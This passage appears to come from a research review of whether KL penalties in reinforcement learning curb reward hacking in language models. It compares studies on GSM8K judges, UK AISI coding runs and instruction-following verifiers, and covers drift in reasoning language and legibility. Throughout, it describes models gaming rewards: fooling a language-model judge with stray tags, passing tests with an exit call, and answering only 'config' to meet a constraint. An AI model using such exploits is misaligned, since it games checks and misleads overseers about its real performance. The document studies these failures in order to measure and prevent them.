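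In one gridworld, the researchers found no workable weight for any of ten seeds, whether they used KL or √χ². In the other three, the share of seeds with a workable weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the gridworld, the divergence and how they turned the learned values into a policy. In tomato watering, where the agent can make dry plants look watered, at most 30% of seeds had a workable weight.

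Laidlaw and colleagues' best penalty raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17 on another version of the same task. They used a different starting policy and tested whether a penalised policy could beat it, which is easier than ranking the best policy first. Opryshko and colleagues calculated their scores from finished policies and did not train any with the penalty, so a penalised run might find a compromise that scores better than all three. The result from Opryshko and colleagues shows how a penalty can fail, but not how often one would fail for language models.

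Their own alternative is to check each new experience before the agent learns from it. The program simulates further training with and without the experience, and discards it if including it would produce a policy with lower value under the agent's current estimate. In the gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. The method needs starting data that contain no hacks, and they did not apply it to language models.

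The second condition does apply to test suites. When an honest solution and an exploit both earn full reward, the condition holds only if the exploit is further from the reference model. This agrees with the filter result.

### Why the penalty helped against the judge but not in the coding runs

In the coding experiments by UK AISI, models learned to exploit the tests at most penalty weights. At a similar weight, the penalty seems to have protected the larger GSM8K model. The explanation offered here is inference, since the two set-ups differ in many ways at once:

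| | Judge on GSM8K | UK AISI coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | 7 to 120 billion |
| Honest success | 37.5% before training, for the larger model | Below 2% |
| Exploit | Many stray brackets and tags | One short trick |
| Prompt describes the exploit | No | Yes |
| Reward | Score from 1 to 5, worth up to 2 points | Pass or fail |
| β | 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.1 |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Share of responses that hack |

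The size of β probably explains the least. Under the judge, hacking could gain at most 2 points, or 40 times β. In the coding runs, normalisation made the advantage of passing over failing at least 2, which is at least 100 times β when β was 0.02 and at least 20 times β when it was 0.1. The two studies therefore cover overlapping ranges of reward relative to β.

The exploit's prior probability probably matters more, and the prompt changes it. The reference model reads the same prompt as the model in training, so a description of an exploit makes it more likely under both, and the penalty on using it shrinks. Suppose a described exit call starts at one in 100. Making it nearly certain then adds a penalty of about 0.09 at β = 0.02, compared with an advantage of at least 2. The judge hack needed many odd tokens that nobody had suggested. If twenty of them each had a probability of one in 100,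 the penalty would be 4.6 points at β = 0.05, more than twice what the judge could award. (The true figure could be much lower, since a model that has written a few stray tags is more likely to write another.)

The reward gap also depends on whether the model can solve the problem without hacking. One step on the judge's scale was worth 0.5 points. If correct answers scored 4 on average and hacked ones 5, the optimum under reverse KL would multiply the odds of a hack relative to a correct answer by about 22,000. A hack that started at one in a million, with correct answers at 37.5%, would then make up about 5.5% of the two combined. If correct answers scored only 3, the hack would make up almost all of that total. In the coding runs, the model usually failed when it didn't use the exploit, so the exploit gained it the full reward.

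These calculations may overstate the penalty's effect. Ackermann and colleagues put the KL term in the loss, where GRPO's usual estimator acts as a forward KL penalty. Under the forward KL formula, a hack would take most of the probability once it outscored other answers by more than about 2β, which is only a fifth of a step on the judge's scale. If that is right, the penalty may only have delayed the hack past the end of the run.

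The penalty could plausibly have delayed the hack because the judge gave graded scores. One stray tag might raise an answer from 3 to 4, and a few more might raise it to 5, so training could reach the full hack through small changes, and the penalty would slow each one. A pass-or-fail test gives no credit for a partial exploit, and the UK prompts described complete exploits. Graded scores can't fully explain the delay, however, because the judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* was also a language model, yet the penalty made little difference to hacking.

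Part of the conflict may come from how hacking was measured. When a hack replaces a wrong answer, accuracy doesn't fall. The penalised GSM8K model could have fooled the judge on many problems it couldn't solve and still scored 55.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring only when the trained policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. The larger unrestrained GSM8K model meets that definition, but the smaller one doesn't, because its accuracy rose from 3.0% to 20.7% even though it had learned the trick with the tags. The coding models solved so few problems that they could hardly get worse.

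An experiment could separate these explanations by starting from the GSM8K set-up and changing one thing at a time:

- describe the trick with the tags in the prompt;
- replace the five-step score with pass or fail;
- use problems that the model solves less than 2% of the time.

Each version would need several seeds at each KL penalty weight (0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), with the same KL estimator and the same treatment of rewards. Before training, the researchers would sample the starting model to measure how often it already uses the trick. After training, they would count hacked and correct answers separately.

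If prior probability is the main cause, describing the hack in the prompt should remove most of the penalty's benefit, even on easy problems. If the reward gap matters more, the benefit should disappear on hard problems even when the prompt doesn't mention the hack. If the graded score is responsible, switching to pass or fail should make the hack appear later or not at all in runs without a penalty, so the penalty would have little to prevent. Longer runs would show whether the penalty stops the hack or only delays it.

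## How far models drift without the penalty, and in what direction

A model trained without a KL penalty can change how long it reasons, which languages it reasons in, how readable its reasoning is, and which strategy it uses to pass the tests. Of these changes, only a change of strategy can be reward hacking. For example, a test suite that runs the final code gives the same reward whether the model reasoned in English or Chinese. The other changes would matter here if they shared a cause with reward hacking or made it more likely, but there is little evidence of either.

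### Longer reasoning and odd self-corrections

*DAPO* claims that a model learning to reason at length diverges significantly from its initial state, but gives no figure. Length alone makes the claim plausible. If a model diverges from its starting version by 0.01 per token, the total divergence is 5 over a 500-token response and 100 over a 10,000-token response, even though the divergence at each token is the same.

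Very long responses in the *DAPO* experiments often contained gibberish and repeated words. *DAPO* traces this to how GRPO averages the loss, first within each response and then across responses, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore barely discourages gibberish in a long failed attempt. This drift came from the averaging rather than the missing KL penalty, and counting every token equally made the growth in length healthier without restoring the penalty.

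Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, also found that when it trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, the model would reach a correct answer, then start an unnecessary check that led it to a wrong one. In one case it reached the right answer, 3507, then introduced a condition that wasn't in the problem and answered 15. The team calls this an "Oops Moment" and describes it as prevalent.

Such a response fails the verifier, whereas an exploit would pass it. Training could still encourage the habit if checking helps more often than it hurts. Suppose a check corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. When the model is right 30% of the time, checking raises its accuracy by 6.4 points, but when it is right 90% of the time, checking lowers its accuracy by 0.8 points. The model could therefore learn the habit early and keep it after it stops helping. Qwen Pilot also found that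 reasoning was more stable when the prompt asked for answers in the format the base model already used, so some of the instability may come from the prompt. The account doesn't compare runs with and without a KL penalty.

### Language mixing

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.001), so dropping the penalty can't explain the mixing.

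The penalty was too small to prevent language switching. Suppose the reference model switches language at one sentence in 100 and the trained model at one in four. The reverse KL is then about 0.6 per sentence, or 30 over 50 sentences. At β = 0.001, that adds a penalty of 0.03, while a passing answer's advantage is at least 2 higher than a failing one's. At *DeepSeekMath*'s weight of 0.04, the penalty would be 1.2, which might have made a difference.

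Mixing languages may also help the model reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies RLVR as the training stage that induces mixing in Chinese-English models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Models were more accurate when they could mix freely than when they were held to one language. That comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of mixing, because holding a model to one language also forces it out of a learned habit. But DeepSeek also found that performance fell slightly when it trained R1 with a small reward for keeping to one language.

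The benefit of mixing languages seems to depend on how the model does it. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) examined more than 80,000 reasoning traces and found that correct answers were associated with semantically accurate switching between languages, and wrong answers with dense switching. These are correlations, and hard problems could cause both dense switching and errors.

Neither paper links language mixing to wrong answers that a verifier accepts. If mixing leads to correct answers, the verifier is rewarding legitimate reasoning in an unusual form, which a stronger KL penalty would still discourage.

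### Illegible reasoning

The most direct test of drift and legibility is *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, by participants in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a research mentoring programme. It used grade-school mathematics to train small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with KL weights from −0.1 to 0.1. A negative weight turns the penalty into a bonus for moving away from the reference model.

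The models often earned the bonus by solving the problem in clear, correct steps and then adding junk, in one case hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes output more predictable, models trained with a weight of −0.05 often stayed fully readable to the end. So a model can move a long way in KL without changing how it solves the problem. The test provides less evidence about hacking, since a checker that compares final numbers offers few exploits.

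The researchers also produced strange text by sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and adding a bonus for randomness. Words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared in the middle of otherwise sound reasoning, and the same words recurred in runs with different random seeds. Accuracy held steady or rose, so the models seem to have learned to ignore these words.

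Larger models may make some use of such text. The SPAR researchers cite Jose (2025), who removed the illegible parts of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, had the model continue from what was left, and found that accuracy fell sharply. The illegible parts may have helped the model answer correctly. But the SPAR researchers point out that accuracy could also have fallen because the edited reasoning was unlike anything the model normally continues from.

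Rewarding length may cause illegibility too. A reader of the post trained Qwen3-4B to forecast events and saw its reasoning get shorter, so they penalised the model for straying from a target length. With a target of 1,000 tokens the reasoning turned strange, and with 1,600 it became complete gibberish. This evidence is only anecdotal, because the reader had deleted the logs.

Illegible text becomes a hack when the grader reads it. In the GSM8K experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, stray brackets and tags earned points because a language model graded the whole response. The same drift earns nothing from an answer checker or a test suite, because these ignore such text.

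### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to its starting model

Models often lose old abilities when they learn new ones. In 2025, two groups found that RL causes much less of this forgetting than supervised fine-tuning does, which is a reason to expect less drift than *DAPO* suggests.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, producing dozens of models with supervised fine-tuning and dozens with GRPO. GRPO used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The fine-tuned models also improved, but they lost much of what they could do before.

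They measured drift by estimating the forward KL on prompts from the new task. This estimate alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, whichever method they used, and 71% in the language models. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had drifted much less.

The explanation is that RL trains on the model's own responses:

1. The model writes several responses, and the verifier accepts some of them.
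2. Among all distributions that contain only accepted responses, the distribution of these accepted ones is the closest to the current model in reverse KL.
3. The update moves the model a little way towards that distribution, and the process repeats.

Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards examples written by someone else, however far those are from its own responses. To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The two that used the model's own responses moved the model less than the two that used responses from other sources, whether or not they also trained against wrong answers. In the image experiment, where the researchers could calculate the closest perfect solution, supervised fine-tuning on that solution caused even less forgetting than RL.

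In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) to GRPO without one. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and the arithmetic game Countdown. Removing the penalty made little difference to learning or forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. The tests for forgetting included two on safety, so the results give no sign that dropping the penalty generally erodes earlier safety training. However, an average over several tests could hide a loss on one.

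Their divergence figures come from runs with a KL penalty (β = 0.05), so they don't measure drift without one, but they do show that drift depends heavily on the task. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached a forward KL of 4.1 after GRPO on general knowledge and 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown. The Countdown run caused no forgetting, and across all their runs the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. In a simulation, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

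Lambert plots the KL divergence from the reference model for one unpenalised run, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model was trained with GRPO on about a million responses. The divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing, a pattern he calls healthy. For agents that use tools, he and his colleagues now worry more about drift between the model being updated and the slightly different copy that wrote the responses. In their terminal-agent recipe, this drift caused no instability when attempts took fewer than five turns and growing instability when they took more than ten.

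### Close to the start can still mean hacking

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL without a penalty converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always pass. This policy is the filtered model if the network can represent that model, and it then keeps the starting model's mix of honest solutions and exploits. If only an exploit passes on some prompt, the closest policy uses it every time.

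The proof treats training as a series of complete projections onto the accepted responses. Ordinary gradient steps in the simple softmax model instead increase the advantage of whichever accepted response starts out more likely. Suppose an honest solution starts at 10% and a lookup at 1%. The filtered model has a reverse KL of 2.2, compared with 2.3 for a policy that always writes the honest solution and 4.6 for one that always writes the lookup. A run could therefore end very close to the minimum while completely changing the mix of responses, in this case for the better. If the starting probabilities were swapped, the run would end similarly close to the minimum but produce only lookups.

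Forward KL, the measure that best predicts forgetting, is poor at detecting new exploits. If an exploit goes from one in a million responses to half of them, it adds only 0.69 to the forward KL. That is about 1% of the Countdown figure, and noise in the estimate could easily hide it. Neither group measured hacking.

### Likelihood under an earlier checkpoint

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) reported a kind of drift that does accompany hacking. In verifiable instruction following, a prompt contains a request and a constraint, and a program checks only the constraint. One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function, with no word appearing more than five times in the explanation. After RL, a model answered with only the word "config", which satisfied the constraint.

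One study compared three pairs of released Olmo 3 models, each with one model from just before RL and one from after it. In every pair, the later model satisfied more constraints, but language-model judges rated its answers worse. Its answers were also less likely under the earlier model. This drift occurred without a KL penalty, but there is no Olmo 3 trained with one for comparison.

They measure likelihood as the average log-probability per token:

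ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π₀( yₜ | request, earlier tokens )

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given both the request and the constraint is proportional to the probability that the answer meets the constraint times its probability given the request alone. The verifier rewards only the first factor. An ordinary KL penalty doesn't exactly supply the second, because its reference model is given the constraint as well as the request, which can make a bare, evasive answer much more likely.

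Rewarding likelihood directly created a new exploit. In a run on Qwen3-1.7B, answers became long and repetitive, since repeated phrases are easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues therefore set a range for each prompt. Before RL, the model writes one answer with the constraint in the prompt and one without it. Their likelihoods, both scored on the request alone, become the lower bound ℓ₀ and the upper bound ℓ₁. The reward, which they call CALIF, then works as follows:

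- Below ℓ₀, an answer gets the ordinary verifier reward.
- Between the bounds, it gets an extra 0.1 if the verifier reward is above zero.
- Above ℓ₁, it gets nothing.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1–10) | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier reward only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
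| With a direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The bonus is small, but group normalisation can make it decisive, as with UK AISI's deduction for unfaithful reasoning. Both bounds were necessary, since quality fell to 2.16 without the lower bound and to 3.51 without the upper bound.

Low likelihood is therefore a useful warning sign in this task, but it doesn't show whether an individual answer is hacked. The evidence consists of averages over many answers, and the repetitive answers were hacks with unusually high likelihood. A good answer to an awkward constraint can also be unlikely given the request alone, which may be one reason why CALIF satisfies fewer constraints than the plain verifier reward.

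The measure would probably work worse on code. Suppose a response contains 300 ordinary tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, followed by a five-token exit call that the earlier model would write once in 100,000 responses. The call lowers the average only to −0.53. Honest-looking reasoning before an exploit would also make the exploit harder to detect from the average, and UK AISI found such reasoning more often in penalised runs. For models that reason before answering, Yoon and colleagues scored only the final answer, so their results don't measure drift in the reasoning.

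In tests of KL weights (β) from 0 to 0.05 with the plain verifier reward, heavier penalties protected quality. At β = 0.05, quality matched its starting value of 3.98, but the model satisfied only 23.0% of constraints, barely more than before training. In this experiment, then, the penalty prevented the hack mainly by keeping the model from learning. CALIF preserved quality about as well, satisfied 28.8% of constraints, and still worked at β = 0.

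### Measuring divergence and hacking in the same runs

A total KL figure can't separate a change of strategy from a change of style, but researchers can split it. If the trained model uses an exploit with probability p and the starting model with probability q, then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = S + p · KL(exploits) + (1 − p) · KL(other responses)

S = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

S is the part of the total that comes from a change in how often the model chooses the exploit. The other two terms measure how differently the two models write once the choice is made, including differences in length, language and legibility. If the exploit rises from one in a million responses to one half, S is 6.2. A style change of 0.05 per token over 1,000 tokens adds 50. A run that never uses the exploit could therefore have a much higher total than one that uses it half the time.

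Comparing these terms in runs with and without a penalty, at equal honest accuracy, would help decide between the competing views. If the penalty suppresses exploits, S should be smaller in the penalised run. If it only preserves the model's original style, S should be about the same in both runs, and the style terms should be smaller in the penalised run. If all the terms match, the penalty was too weak to have an effect, as *DAPO*'s argument implies.

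No published study appears to report all of this for a programmatic verifier. The nearest ones each cover part of it:

| Study | Penalty weights | Divergence reported | Hacking measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Several | Yes | Yes, but with a learned reward |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 0 | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 0 and 0.05 | For β = 0.05 | No |
| UK AISI, June study | With and without | On reasoning tokens | Yes |
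| Yoon and colleagues | 0 to 0.05 | No, likelihood under the earlier model instead | Through answer quality |

The UK AISI study comes closest, but its prompt described the exploits, so they were probably not rare to begin with. Researchers could calculate the missing figures for existing experiments by labelling the saved responses for exploits and scoring them under the starting model, which requires no retraining.
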